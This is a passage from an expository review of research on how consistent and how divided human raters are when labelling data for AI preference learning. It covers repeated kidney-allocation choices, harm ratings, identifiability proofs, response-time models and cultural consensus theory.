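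The two teams also looked for changes in how people decided. Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In Study Two, models of the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs, and models of different people agreed on 73%. Models of a simulated participant who followed one fixed rule agreed on only 89%, so some of the disagreement comes from having just 60 choices per session. The models used to compare different people had more data, because each was trained on all of a person's sessions. The difference between 80% and 73% therefore probably understates how much more people agree with themselves than with others.

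Some participants in the study by Keswani and colleagues relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, or they may have been working out what mattered most to them. A developer would want to ignore the first kind of change and learn from the second, but can't tell which it was from the choices alone. One type of model also had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for participants whose answers and apparent decision rules were both unstable than for those who were stable in both respects.

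### Changes of mind that don't last

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) explain why it matters whether people change their moral judgements for a reason. People object if someone condemns capital punishment on Monday and accepts it on Tuesday without having learned anything new, but nobody objects if a diner orders pasta one day and pizza the next.

In one study, 288 people judged six dilemmas about sacrificing one person so that five others could live, then judged them again six to eight days later with different names for the characters. They rated each dilemma on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it". About 14% of the ratings crossed the midpoint the second time, changing by an average of 3.6 points. The share was 8% for a dilemma about a surgeon who could kill a patient for their organs and 20% for one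 about someone who could divert poisonous gas from five workers to one. Almost half the participants (46%) never crossed the midpoint on any dilemma.

When 241 of the participants answered a third time, those who had switched sides on a dilemma between the first two rounds were more likely to switch again. Only 16% of participants said they had changed their mind after thinking about a dilemma or discussing it, and they accounted for about a fifth of the switches. Both findings are evidence against lasting changes of mind, which most of the switches should have been if people had good reasons for them. But the findings don't distinguish between the other explanations, since someone who makes a mistake in the second round and returns to their usual answer in the third also switches twice.

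The dilemmas are extreme, so real decisions might be steadier. But *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, from an earlier project by Rehren, found that answers to two questionnaires about general moral views were about as stable as answers to dilemmas.

Raters can also change their answers to questions that aren't about values. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored 250 texts for subjectivity a second time. Their second scores correlated with each other at 0.68, more strongly than either annotator's second scores correlated with their own first scores. The researchers had chosen many of the texts because the original scores differed, which makes first-round agreement look worse than it was. Even so, if each annotator had applied a fixed personal standard, their scores probably would not have moved this much closer together.

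### The same reply, rated 10, 50 and 100

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same instability in two existing data sets of feedback on AI. In PRISM, people score chatbots' replies during conversations. In PluriHarms, 100 people rate how harmful various prompts are, from 0 to 100. Few items repeat exactly, so the researchers used a language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and looked for pairs of prompts with similar embeddings that the same person had rated. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores were at least 15 points apart.

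By this definition, 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms were inconsistent. The median rater was inconsistent on 56% of their pairs in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms. The PRISM result depends heavily on which pairs are included, since a robustness check on a pool of about 44,000 pairs gives 55%.

The 36% for PluriHarms overstates instability. All 673 comparisons come from seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in four of those pairs the two prompts deserved different ratings. In one of these four, the first prompt asks how a school records and shares grades, and the second asks what personal details the school keeps about pupils. A rater who scores the second prompt 20 points higher counts as inconsistent, although the researchers also considered it more harmful.

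The 44 cases in PRISM where a rater gave different scores to exactly the same prompt and reply from the same model avoid this problem. The scores differed by 35 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the cases by probable cause:

| Content | No opinion | Built on the spot | Misread the task | Real but unsettled view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings, thanks and similar | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
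| Factual | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Subjective | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Value-laden | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Writing and other tasks | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

One rater scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classed this as a non-attitude because they couldn't think of a preference that would explain it. When a chatbot declined to say whether Kanye West is a good role model, a rater scored the reply at 87 and 54 on two occasions. The researchers classed this as a constructed preference, since the reply could seem balanced or evasive. In another case, the chatbot repeated the user's prompt and received scores of 47 and 1, which suggests that the rater hadn't read the reply properly the first time. The only unsettled view was about whether a chatbot should agree that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person, where the rater gave scores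 of 63 and 85.

Only four of the 44 cases are about values, and none of those four is a non-attitude. The evidence that raters have no opinion comes from greetings and facts. The classification is also partly circular, because the researchers decided whether a rater lacked an opinion by asking whether anyone could plausibly have one about the content. They acknowledge that other people might classify the cases differently, and that looking only at inconsistent ratings can't show how common non-attitudes are. Hidden context may also explain some cases. One rater who gave the same "You're welcome!" message both 100 and 50 might have been scoring the advice that came before it.

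### Two ways to ask about a reactor

PluriHarms shows how the same person responds to different wordings, whereas earlier experiments on moral framing showed each wording to a different group. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, consider that design inadequate for estimating how large framing effects are. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three of the seven pairs of wordings to be equivalent requests, and 17% of the ratings on those pairs differed by more than 30 points.

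In one pair, the first prompt asks how to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms. The second asks for a plan to maximise power by changing boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. One rater scored the first prompt 100 and the second 0. Across all raters, the average score fell from 80 to 65, and 24% of raters gave the two prompts scores more than 30 points apart.

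Differences this large are unlikely to be ordinary noise, but it's debatable whether the requests are equivalent. "Maximise power" could sound like an engineer's aim, and "ignoring alarms" like sabotage. In another supposedly equivalent pair, one question is which degrees are common among senior executives at Goldman Sachs, and the other is where its chief executive went to college. Those are different questions, even if both are harmless. One researcher made these judgements of equivalence, and Ghafouri and colleagues say independent validation would strengthen them.

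### What removing inconsistent raters does to the labels

Ghafouri and colleagues report that, for 18.6% of prompts, removing the less consistent raters reverses the majority's verdict on whether the prompt is harmful. They define inconsistency differently, however. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and computed the variance of each rater's scores within a theme. They then divided it by the variance expected from the same number of that rater's scores picked at random. A low ratio counts as consistent.

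Raters with ratios below the median scored prompts as 13 points more harmful on average. In simulations that repeatedly drew five raters per prompt, drawing only from the more consistent half reversed 17 of the majority verdicts reached with all raters, and drawing only from the less consistent half reversed 11. The paper doesn't explain how it gets from these counts to 18.6%.

The ratio doesn't measure whether people change their answers. Suppose one rater gives five different prompts about privacy scores of 90, 95, 100, 100 and 100, and another gives them 10, 30, 50, 80 and 100. The variances are 16 and 1,064. If the two raters' scores vary equally across the whole data set, the second rater gets a far higher ratio, yet each might repeat their own scores exactly next week. The second rater may draw finer distinctions between the prompts.

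Scores near the top of the scale also have less room to vary. A strict rater who scores every prompt in a theme close to 100 will therefore look consistent, which could explain much of the link between consistency and severity. Dividing by the rater's own overall variance corrects for people who use a narrow range everywhere, but not for scores that bunch at the top within one theme. Filtering by this ratio could reduce a mixed crowd to its stricter half, and the verdicts would then have reversed because the filter changed whose standards counted. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve an AI system trained on the ratings.

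### Inattention and better noise models

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone doesn't explain these inconsistencies, because they persist among people who pass attention checks and rate clear cases consistently, and they vary with wording and type of content. This argument is more convincing for difficult judgements than for greetings, since a person can pass an attention check and still not care what score "Hi there!" gets. The kidney studies support the argument because participants took longer over their unusual answers.

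Another objection is that statisticians can already model noise that varies by rater and item. Ghafouri and colleagues agree but think such models would combine cases that need different treatment. Suppose two raters each choose reply A half the time. One has thought about both replies and finds them equally good, while the other has no opinion about either. If a model uses only their choices, a score gap of zero fits both raters equally well, even though only the first rater's answers contain information about the replies. A third rater who always chooses whichever reply comes first would also pick A half the time if the order were random, but a model could detect this if the data recorded the order.

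They add that the inconsistency they found leans towards milder harm ratings, which a standard model of symmetric noise would miss. This part of the reply is weaker because it depends on the ratio.

Repeating some questions would be cheaper than building a more elaborate model from one answer per rater to each question. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 job. Repetition can identify unstable raters but can't separate constructed preferences from non-attitudes. To separate them, the requester also needs to vary the wording, and could offer an "unsure" button.

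### How much one person's answers can reveal

Suppose a participant would choose patient A on 70% of occasions. A single question gives the less usual answer 30% of the time. Asking on nine separate occasions and taking the majority reduces that chance to about 10%, if the answers are independent. Someone who chooses each patient half the time has no usual choice for repeated questions to find. If the answer depends on the wording, repeating one version may produce a very stable result that another version would reverse. The requester can then learn, at most, how this person responds to each wording.

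People who change their answers can still have values. The participants who wavered over the controversial kidney pairs were about 99% stable on the easy ones. In one easy pair, the first patient would gain 20 years of life, had two elderly dependants and had waited five years. The second would gain five years, had no dependants and had waited three. Almost everyone chose the first patient every time. In the most evenly split pair, one patient would gain ten more years of life and had more working hours, while the other had waited longer and had an elderly dependant. A person can be sure that all these things matter without having decided how many years of life outweigh two years of waiting.

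## Whether data can tell error from real disagreement

Suppose 1,000 people each compare the same two kidney patients once, and 500 of them choose patient A. At least three different crowds could produce this result. In the first, people have no settled view, so each in effect tosses a coin. In the second, half are convinced that A should get the kidney and half are just as convinced that B should. In the third, everyone thinks the patients' claims can't be compared, but the form has only two buttons, so they click one at random.

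If the voters tossed a coin, they would probably accept either patient. If they form two firm camps, they need some way to settle their dispute. If they reject the comparison, they need to be asked a different question. The hospital can't tell which case it faces because it has only 500 votes for each patient, and more votes of the same kind would only make the 50% estimate more precise.

### Three numbers behind a split vote

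Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out exactly how much such a vote leaves undetermined. They assume each rater has a stable hidden type, which can include both values and lasting habits, such as a particular way of reading the question. A response is +1 for A, −1 for B, and 0 for anything else, such as a tie, a refusal or a judgement that the options can't be compared. When the form allows only A or B, a rater whose response is 0 picks either one with equal probability.

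Let m be the average response that a rater would give to the question over many repetitions. It is 1 for someone who always chooses A, 0.5 for someone who chooses A 75% of the time and B otherwise, and 0 for someone who tosses a coin or never has a preference. Three quantities then describe the crowd:

- μ, the mean preference, is the average of m over all raters.
- τ, the persistent disagreement, is the variance of m between raters. It is 0 if everyone has the same m and 1 if two equal camps never waver.
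- α, the non-binary share, is how often the response is 0.

All three crowds in the kidney example have μ = 0. The coin-tossers have τ = 0 and α = 0, the two camps have τ = 1 and α = 0, and the people who can't compare the patients have τ = 0 and α = 1.

If each anonymous rater makes one forced choice, the share choosing A is (1 + μ)/2. Unlimited data of this kind therefore identify μ, but they restrict the other two quantities only to

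0 ≤ α ≤ 1 − |μ| and 0 ≤ τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

A vote of 70% for A and 30% for B, where μ is 0.4, could arise in several ways. Everyone may have the same mild preference and choose A 70% of the time, which makes τ zero. Or 70% may firmly prefer A and 30% firmly prefer B, which makes τ 0.84. Or 40% may firmly prefer A while the other 60% have no preference and choose A or B with equal probability, in which case all of B's votes come from people with no preference.

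The upper limits follow from a constraint on each rater. A rater who has no preference for a fraction a of the time can lean towards A or B only the rest of the time, so |m| ≤ 1 − a. Averaging over raters gives |μ| ≤ 1 − α. Since m lies between −1 and 1, m² ≤ |m|, so the average of m² is also at most 1 − α. The variance τ is the average of m² minus μ², so it is at most 1 − α − μ².

To prove that every combination within these limits can occur, Saravanan and colleagues construct two crowds for any permitted μ and α. The first consists of identical raters, so its τ is 0. The second contains only people who always choose A, people who always choose B and people who never have a preference, so its τ is 1 − α − μ². Mixing the two crowds in different proportions gives every τ in between without changing μ or α. For an even vote with α = 0, the first crowd is the coin-tossers and the second is the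 two camps. With α = 1, both are the crowd that can't compare the patients.

No test that uses only forced choices can tell apart two crowds with the same μ. Its error rates for the two crowds add up to 100%, so it must be wrong at least half the time about one of them. Fixing a misspecified model, like those in earlier sections, would not solve this, because an analyst can know the exact probability of every possible vote and still not know why people disagreed.

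Assuming that undecided raters flip a fair coin is also optimistic, because they may tend to click the longer of two replies, for example. If nobody has a preference but 70% click the longer reply, the result is the same 70% to 30% split as above, even though μ is zero. When the analyst doesn't know how undecided raters choose, forced choices don't identify even the mean preference.

### Asking twice and allowing "neither"

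A requester could separate the three crowds by asking the same person the same question again and adding a button for people who don't want to choose.

| Crowd | One forced choice | Same person, two forced choices | Choice with a "neither" button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-tossers | 50% to 50% | Answers differ half the time | 50% to 50%, nobody abstains |
| Two firm camps | 50% to 50% | Answers never differ | 50% to 50%, nobody abstains |
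| Can't compare | 50% to 50% | Answers differ half the time | Everybody abstains |

Asking people the same question more than once identifies those in the two firm camps, but it doesn't separate people who choose at random from people who can't compare the patients. A "can't compare" button identifies the people who can't compare them, but a requester also needs the repeated questions to separate those who choose at random from the firm camps.

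The share of people who press the button gives α directly, while τ has to be calculated from repeated answers. If answers are coded +1 and −1, the product of two answers is 1 when they agree and −1 when they differ, so the chance that they differ is (1 − average product)/2.

Two different raters answer independently, so the average product of their answers is μ × μ. The chance that they disagree is

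D_between = (1 − μ²)/2

For one rater who answers twice, the average product is m × m. Averaged over all raters, m² equals μ² + τ, by the definition of variance. The chance that a rater's two answers differ is therefore

D_within = (1 − μ² − τ)/2

Subtracting one from the other gives

D_between − D_within = τ/2

The rate at which different people disagree, D_between, exceeds the rate at which one person's repeated answers disagree, D_within, by half the persistent disagreement, τ. Dividing τ by 1 − μ², the total variance of a single answer, gives the share of the variance that comes from stable differences between people, which also equals 1 − D_within/D_between. If different people disagree 40% of the time and the same person disagrees with their earlier answer 10% of the time, stable differences account for three quarters of the variance.

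The identity assumes that a rater's two answers are independent once we know their type. Memory would violate this assumption. If every rater answers by tossing a coin, but half remember their first answer and repeat it, the two answers will differ 25% of the time instead of 50%, and the formula will give τ = 0.5 for a crowd with no stable differences. A bad mood that lasts all afternoon will also look like a lasting trait if both answers come from that afternoon. Spacing out the repeats reduces both problems, but over a longer gap some people will change their minds for good reasons, and the formula counts those changes as instability.

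A single "neither" button also merges people who think the options are equally good with people who think they can't be compared. Saravanan and colleagues show that two separate buttons would identify the size of each group. Repeating the question with a button available also shows whether the same people abstain each time and whether they lean towards one option when they do choose.

They tested their formulas on simulated crowds that cast the same forced-choice votes but disagreed for different reasons. For each question, the method had to choose between treating disagreement as noise, personalising the result and asking for more information. It did little better than guessing when it had only forced choices, and could reliably make all three decisions only when it had both repeats and abstentions. But the simulated raters followed the proofs' assumptions, so the test confirms the mathematics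 and gives no evidence about how people behave.

The simulations used at most 64 repeat pairs per question. With 64 pairs, the estimate of τ for an evenly split question with a true τ of 0.35 has a standard error of about 0.12. Reducing that to 0.05 would take about 350 pairs. Few requesters could afford this for every question, so they would have to repeat a small sample of questions or pool similar ones.

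### How much of the kidney disagreement was stable?

Boerstler and colleagues had people choose between the same pairs of kidney patients up to 20 times, so the identity applies to their results. On the most evenly split pair, participants chose one patient 52.9% of the time and the other 47.1%. Two answers drawn at random from the whole group would differ with probability 2 × 0.529 × 0.471, or about 0.50.

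The disagreement within people depends on each person's stability s, because two of that person's answers differ with probability 2s(1 − s). Stability averaged 86.4% with a standard deviation of 14.4 percentage points. The average of s² is the square of the mean plus the square of the standard deviation, so the average of 2s(1 − s) is

2 × (0.864 − 0.864² − 0.144²) ≈ 0.19

This is less than the 24% for a person of exactly average stability, because some participants almost never changed their answer. The persistent disagreement is then τ = 2 × (0.498 − 0.194), or about 0.61. The same calculation for three other pairs gives:

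| Pair | Different people disagree | Same person disagrees | τ | Share of variance from stable differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy 1 | 1.6% | 1.7% | About 0 | None |
| Controversial 1 | 46.5% | 20.4% | 0.52 | 56% |
| Controversial 2 | 49.8% | 19.4% | 0.61 | 61% |
| Controversial 3 | 40.4% | 17.1% | 0.47 | 58% |

On the easy pair, a participant was as likely to disagree with their own earlier answer as with somebody else's, so the few votes for the less popular patient look like slips or passing doubts rather than the view of a minority. On the controversial pairs, roughly three fifths of the variance comes from stable differences between people, and the rest from people changing their answers. A model that treated all the disagreement on these pairs as noise, or every vote as a settled view, would therefore be wrong about a large share of it.

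These are rough calculations from published averages, and Boerstler and colleagues don't report τ. A person's stability over 20 answers slightly overstates their long-run consistency. Correcting for this lowers the figure for the most evenly split pair from 0.61 to about 0.59. The sample was small, and participants who remembered a pair from an earlier session would raise τ.

Participants had no "neither" button, so their answers provide little information about α. With μ close to zero and τ at 0.61, the limits allow 0 to 39% of the responses on that pair to be random choices by people who would have preferred not to choose.

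Different groups of people can also have the same τ. It would be 0.61 if everyone chose their favourite patient 89% of the time, or if 61% of people always chose the same patient and 39% chose at random. With 20 answers per person, researchers can see how consistency varies across the whole group. Just over a quarter of the participants never changed their answer on this pair, a few split their choices almost evenly, and most were in between.

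### From single questions to whole outlooks

Persistent disagreement about one pair of options doesn't show what else people disagree about. A developer might want to know how many kinds of rater there are and what each kind prefers, but comparing two options at a time may not be enough to find out.

Suppose the user who has just lost their job could get one of three replies. One offers information about benefits, one offers sympathy, and one suggests something to do that afternoon. Half of the raters rank them benefits, sympathy, activity, and the other half rank them in the opposite order. If each rater compares only one pair, every pair splits 50% to 50%. The splits would be the same if half of the raters instead ranked them sympathy, benefits, activity, and the other half ranked them in the reverse of that order.

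The two crowds produce identical data, but a developer should treat them differently. In one crowd, sympathy is everyone's second choice, while in the other, half the raters like it best and half like it least. If each rater ranked all three replies, a handful of rankings would show which crowd it was.

Raheja and Pochhi's survey of preference learning, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), states that when raters have different preferences, pairwise comparisons don't identify the mix of preference types, and rankings of three or more replies are needed. Saravanan and colleagues credit Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) with showing that rankings can restore identifiability where binary comparisons fail. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) attributes the failure to confounding between the preferences of different groups, which can't be separated without richer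 feedback or additional structure.

In the example, asking each rater to compare all three pairs would work as well as asking for a ranking, because no rater wavers and each rater's three answers form a consistent order. A rater who wavers might choose benefits over sympathy, sympathy over activity, and activity over benefits. The requester would then have to work out whether the cycle was a mistake or a real feature of how that rater compares the replies.

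Collecting rankings doesn't remove the need to ask the same person again. Someone who ranks three replies once may rank them differently next week, so a requester could mistake one person's passing moods for several types of rater. Saravanan and colleagues suggest first repeating questions to check that there are stable differences, then using rankings to find out what form they take.

### What response times add

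Choices also leave out how strongly people feel. Someone who barely prefers reply A and someone who would be appalled by reply B both cast one vote for A. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that anonymous pairwise choices aren't enough to recover the average strength of preference when raters differ.

Suppose 70% of raters have a score gap of 1 in favour of A, and 30% have a gap of 3 in favour of B. The average gap is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, which favours B. But under the Bradley-Terry formula, A gets 52.6% of the votes. The vote would be about the same if every rater had a gap of 0.1 in favour of A.

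*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording how long each choice takes. It uses the drift-diffusion model, a standard psychological model of quick decisions. The model treats deciding as a random walk that starts at zero and drifts towards one option at a rate v, the difference in value between the options for that person. The person chooses A when the walk reaches a boundary at b, or B when it reaches −b. The stronger the preference, the steeper the drift, and the faster and more consistent the answer tends to be. The probability of choosing A, regardless of the time taken, is 1/(1 + e^(−2bv)), which is the Bradley-Terry formula.

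With b = 0.5, the drift equals the score gap in the example. The model then gives an average decision time of 0.15 units for the 30% who strongly prefer B, 0.23 for the 70% who prefer A, and 0.21 overall. If everyone had a gap of 0.1, the votes would be the same but the average would be 0.25, so the divided crowd takes about a sixth less time to answer.

Echenique and colleagues use this to estimate the average preference. They multiply each choice, +1 or −1, by a weight that depends on its response time, with large weights for very fast choices. They prove that one smooth weighting function makes the expected result equal v for every possible v, so averaging over the crowd gives the average preference whatever mix of people it contains. The weights depend on b, which is unknown. The researchers estimate b from the fastest answers, because a walk almost never reaches a distant boundary in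 a very short time. The method works even if each anonymous rater makes only one choice.

In simulations, the error of this estimate kept shrinking as the data grew, while a Bradley-Terry fit to the choices alone levelled off at a wrong answer. Echenique and colleagues also tested the estimate on 13,793 real decisions by 98 people, who chose between a small sum today and a larger one after a delay of up to a year. They fitted each person's preferences about money and waiting separately, then used the average as the target. With 5,000 anonymous choices, the estimate that used response times had a cosine similarity of 0.998 to the target (1 is a perfect match), while the fit to choices alone levelled off at about 0.994. On this task, response times slightly improved an estimate that was already good.

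Moral judgements might suit the model less well. The model assumes that everyone has the same boundary, or is equally cautious. A careful person with strong views may answer slowly, and the method would then underestimate how strongly they feel. Longer replies also take longer to read. A worker who clicks at random without reading looks like someone with intense preferences, and a few such workers could distort the estimate of b because it depends on the fastest answers. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for reading time and for differences in caution, but their experiments don't test these adjustments on judgements of harm or helpfulness.

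The kidney study gives mixed evidence about whether the model applies to moral choices. Participants took longer over answers that went against their usual choice, but the basic model predicts that, for a given person and pair, both answers take equally long on average. The difference may still fit the model, because people who find a pair difficult answer more slowly and also give most of the unusual answers. Comparing response times within each person would show whether this fully explains the difference.

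Response times recover only an average preference, so they don't replace repeated judgements or rankings. A crowd in which a minority strongly prefers B could have the same average, −0.2, as a crowd in which everyone mildly prefers B.

### Why behaviour doesn't separate values from mistakes

Even if a requester collected repeated judgements, rankings and response times, they would know only how each rater responds. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a complete record of someone's behaviour doesn't determine what they value unless we assume something about the mistakes they make.

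One model splits a person into two parts. A reward function R gives a value to every action in every situation, and a planner p turns R into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, bias and confusion. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R), and has to infer both parts from it.

Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because the planner that turns rewards into behaviour can ignore the reward and always produce the observed behaviour. Suppose a participant always gives the kidney to the patient who has waited longer. She may think that waiting matters and choose accordingly, have no preference between the patients and follow a habit, or want the newest patient to get the kidney and choose wrongly every time. All three explanations predict every choice she will ever make.

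More observation usually helps with uncertainty about preferences. If we don't know whether someone took an umbrella because of the rain or because they like the umbrella, we can watch them on a dry day. But Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observation can't help. This behaviour includes what the person would say about their own mistakes. To treat "I chose wrongly" as true, the observer must assume that such statements are usually reliable.

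Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out that a woman wants the opposite of everything she chooses. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing both takes only a few extra symbols, so the explanation that she always chooses wrongly is about as simple as the explanation that she always chooses correctly. It is also simple to explain her behaviour as a fixed habit with no preferences behind it, since a program that produces the behaviour needs only a short addition to describe such a person. Armstrong and Mindermann expect a sensible account of human biases to be longer, because it has to specify which of our habits are biases.

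The argument about simplicity is weaker than the one-line proof. A sensible account of human values may be very long, but that doesn't mean a shorter program would produce the same behaviour. The shortest program might work by representing a person's goals and biases, and the habit explanation would then be slightly longer, since it would have to contain that program. The same reasoning may also wrongly imply that physicists can't find simple laws, since any sequence of physical events fits a "law" that lists those events. The reversed explanation is harder to dismiss because it is almost as simple as the original, whatever the shortest program is.

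The Dawid-Skene model has a similar ambiguity, which an analyst can resolve by assuming that one rater does better than chance. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that assumptions can solve their problem. They call these assumptions "normative" because they concern what counts as a good decision, and observation alone cannot establish them. People constantly judge each other to be irrational and often agree, which suggests that they already share many of these assumptions.

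Fairly modest assumptions may be enough for rating tasks. For example, we could assume that people usually choose what they prefer when the choice is easy and they have understood it, which rules out the woman who always gets it wrong. We could also assume that someone who withdraws an answer after noticing that they misread the question was mistaken before and not afterwards. Boerstler and colleagues made a similar assumption when they treated going back on a choice as a sign of a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite work that succeeds in inferring a person's preferences together with particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future, by assuming in advance what form the bias takes.

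These assumptions help most with slips and misunderstandings, which people recognise when someone points them out. They help less when a person stands by a judgement that others consider prejudiced. Calling that judgement a mistake requires an assumption about which values are right, and the raters may disagree about that too.

Disagreement can persist without being legitimate. Saravanan and colleagues say that τ includes stable misreadings along with stable values. Suppose a kidney participant thinks that "years waiting" means the years a patient can still afford to wait, and so in all ten sessions favours the patient with the lower number. That participant is perfectly stable and adds to τ, but would probably change every answer after a short explanation. Conversely, an indifferent participant who keeps switching between the patients counts as unstable without having made any mistake.

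## Models that allow more than one true answer

A modeller who doubts that every item has one true label can keep most of the Dawid-Skene model and change only what it treats as hidden. Raters still make mistakes, but what they report may be an opinion drawn from a spread of opinions, an answer shared by their culture, or an answer of their own. These models can explain disagreement that the original would count as error, but they have more unknowns, so they need more data or stronger assumptions.

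### A spread of opinions for each item

Well-trained experts can disagree about whether a web page is relevant to a search because they care about different things. In *Latent Distribution Assumption for Unbiased and Consistent Consensus Modelling*, Fedorova, Gusev and Serdyukov (2019) concluded that such an item may have no unique true label. Their model gives each item its own distribution of opinions, for example 70% "relevant" and 30% "irrelevant". For each rating, the model draws an opinion from this distribution, which the rater then reports with the usual errors.

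The sum and the product in the Dawid-Skene formula change places. The new model adds up the possible opinions separately for each rater and then multiplies:

P(y₁, …, y_J) = [Σₖ qₖ × θ₁(k, y₁)] × … × [Σₖ qₖ × θ_J(k, y_J)]

Here qₖ is the share of opinion k for this item, and θⱼ is rater j's confusion matrix, as before.

Suppose 210 raters label one item, each reports correctly 80% of the time, and the result is 110 "yes" to 100 "no". If the item has one true label, the ten extra "yes" votes put the odds for "yes" at about a million to one, even though 100 raters would then have been wrong when we would expect only 42. In the new model, the expected share of "yes" answers is 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q), where q is the share of opinion in favour. Setting this equal to 110/210 gives q = 0.54.

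Fedorova and colleagues prove that this estimate approaches the true share as more raters answer. The one-true-label probability instead approaches 0 or 1, even if opinion is split 51 to 49. But the proof takes the raters' accuracy as known. For raters who err equally often in both directions, the chance p of a "yes" satisfies

p − 0.5 = (2a − 1) × (q − 0.5)

where a is the rater's accuracy. An item with 62% "yes" answers could have a 70% share of opinion and raters who are 80% accurate, a 65% share and 90% accuracy, or a 62% share and no mistakes at all. If we move every item's split closer to even and raise every rater's accuracy to match, all the probabilities stay the same, so more ratings of this kind wouldn't help. A few items on which everyone is sure to hold the same opinion would settle it, because any dissenting answer to them must be a mistake.

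Fedorova and colleagues fitted one-true-label and distribution versions of three standard models to seven crowdsourcing data sets and scored them against experts' labels. The distribution version picked the expert's label more often in 13 of 21 comparisons and had a better log loss in 18. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes, and it equals 1 when every label is given the same probability. On photos of smiles, which raters sorted into genuine and merely polite, a model with a difficulty for each photo had a log loss of 0.75 in its distribution version and 2.07 in its one-true-label version, which is worse than giving both labels equal probability.

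With only three labels per photo, the more flexible distribution version did worse on both measures than the one-true-label version of the same model, but it overtook that version as the number of labels increased. On pairs of sentences, where a single right answer is more plausible, the one-true-label version had the better log loss (0.31 against 0.38). These tests can't show that the estimated splits are right, because the experts supplied one label per item. Fedorova and colleagues checked the splits only on simulated data that followed their own assumption.

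Later models predict the split from an item's text, so they can be used on posts that nobody has rated. Xu and Jurgens describe a typical training objective with two parts. One trains the model to predict individual ratings, and the other trains it to match the observed share of each answer. That share is imprecise when there are few raters. With five raters from an evenly divided population, its standard error is 22 percentage points.

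A distribution records how opinion splits but not who holds which view. The model draws a new opinion each time someone rates the item, so a crowd of coin-tossers and a crowd split into two equal camps with firm views both get the same 50/50 distribution. In the earlier crowd of seven raters and three dissenters, two dissenters nearly always agree with each other on contested posts. Under the model, they would agree no more often than two raters from opposite camps with the same accuracy.

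### An answer key for each culture

Anthropologists have a related problem. Someone who asks villagers which diseases are contagious wants to know what the village believes, but doesn't know at first which villagers are well informed. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) set out what is now called cultural consensus theory, a way to infer both the village's beliefs and how well informed each villager is from the pattern of agreement in their answers.

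The theory assumes that all informants share one answer key, answer independently, and are as likely to know the answer to one question as to another. Informant i knows an answer with probability Dᵢ, called competence, and otherwise guesses among L options. Two informants give the same answer if they both know it, or if luck brings them together, so the chance of a match is

M₁₂ = D₁D₂ + (1 − D₁D₂)/L

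which rearranges to

D₁D₂ = (L × M₁₂ − 1)/(L − 1)

For true-or-false questions, the right-hand side is 2M₁₂ − 1. This is the same product rule that recovered the accuracies of the dog raters, with D in place of a. With more than three informants there are more equations than unknowns, so the researchers use factor analysis to find the competences that best fit all the pairs. They then use Bayes' rule to infer the answer key, giving more weight to more competent informants.

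Romney and colleagues had the answer key to a 40-question quiz and tried the method on 41 students' responses. The competences estimated without the key correlated at 0.93 with those calculated from it, and the inferred key was right on 39 questions. The exception was a statement that an actor called Burton played Spartacus, which most of the students believed. With responses from only four students, the method still got 37 answers right.

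Under the theory, a single culture should produce the same rank-one pattern that Parisi and colleagues describe for raters with a single target. To check for this pattern with factor analysis, researchers test whether the first factor is positive for every informant and several times as large as the second. For the quiz, it was five times as large.

The check gave opposite results for two sets of beliefs in a Guatemalan town, where Weller had asked people to sort 27 diseases. When 24 people said which diseases were contagious, the first factor accounted for 69% of the variance and the second for 8%. When 23 people said which diseases needed hot or cold medicine, the figures were 23% and 20%, and 11 people had negative values on the first factor. The other 12 didn't share a single answer key either. These informants had no common cultural belief about hot and cold medicine, though many writers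 had assumed there was one in Latin America.

Passing the check doesn't make the answers true. Of the 24 informants, 17 said that polio was not contagious. If all of them had the average competence of 0.82, this majority would put the odds of "not contagious" at about ten billion to one (log-odds of about 23). The model correctly identifies what the townspeople believe, but polio does spread from person to person. Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder (2014) make this distinction in *Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses*, where they contrast cultural truth with the ground truth that forecasters look for.

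Cultural truth suits a requester who wants to know whether a community regards a post as acceptable. That question has an answer even if there are no moral facts. But a reformer who knows the local norm perfectly and gives their own view instead would get a low competence score, as Ruth did alongside Sam and Tom. Romney and colleagues also say the theory is for shared beliefs and doesn't suit idiosyncratic preferences.

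The check can miss a small disagreement. In the crowd of seven and three, whose camps disagree on 40% of the posts, the first factor is about 2.6 times as large as the second, a ratio low enough that it should worry an analyst. If the camps disagreed on only 10% of the posts, the first factor would be about 11 times as large, and the analyst would conclude that all ten raters shared one culture. The key would then give the larger camp's answer to every contested post.

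### Finding several cultures

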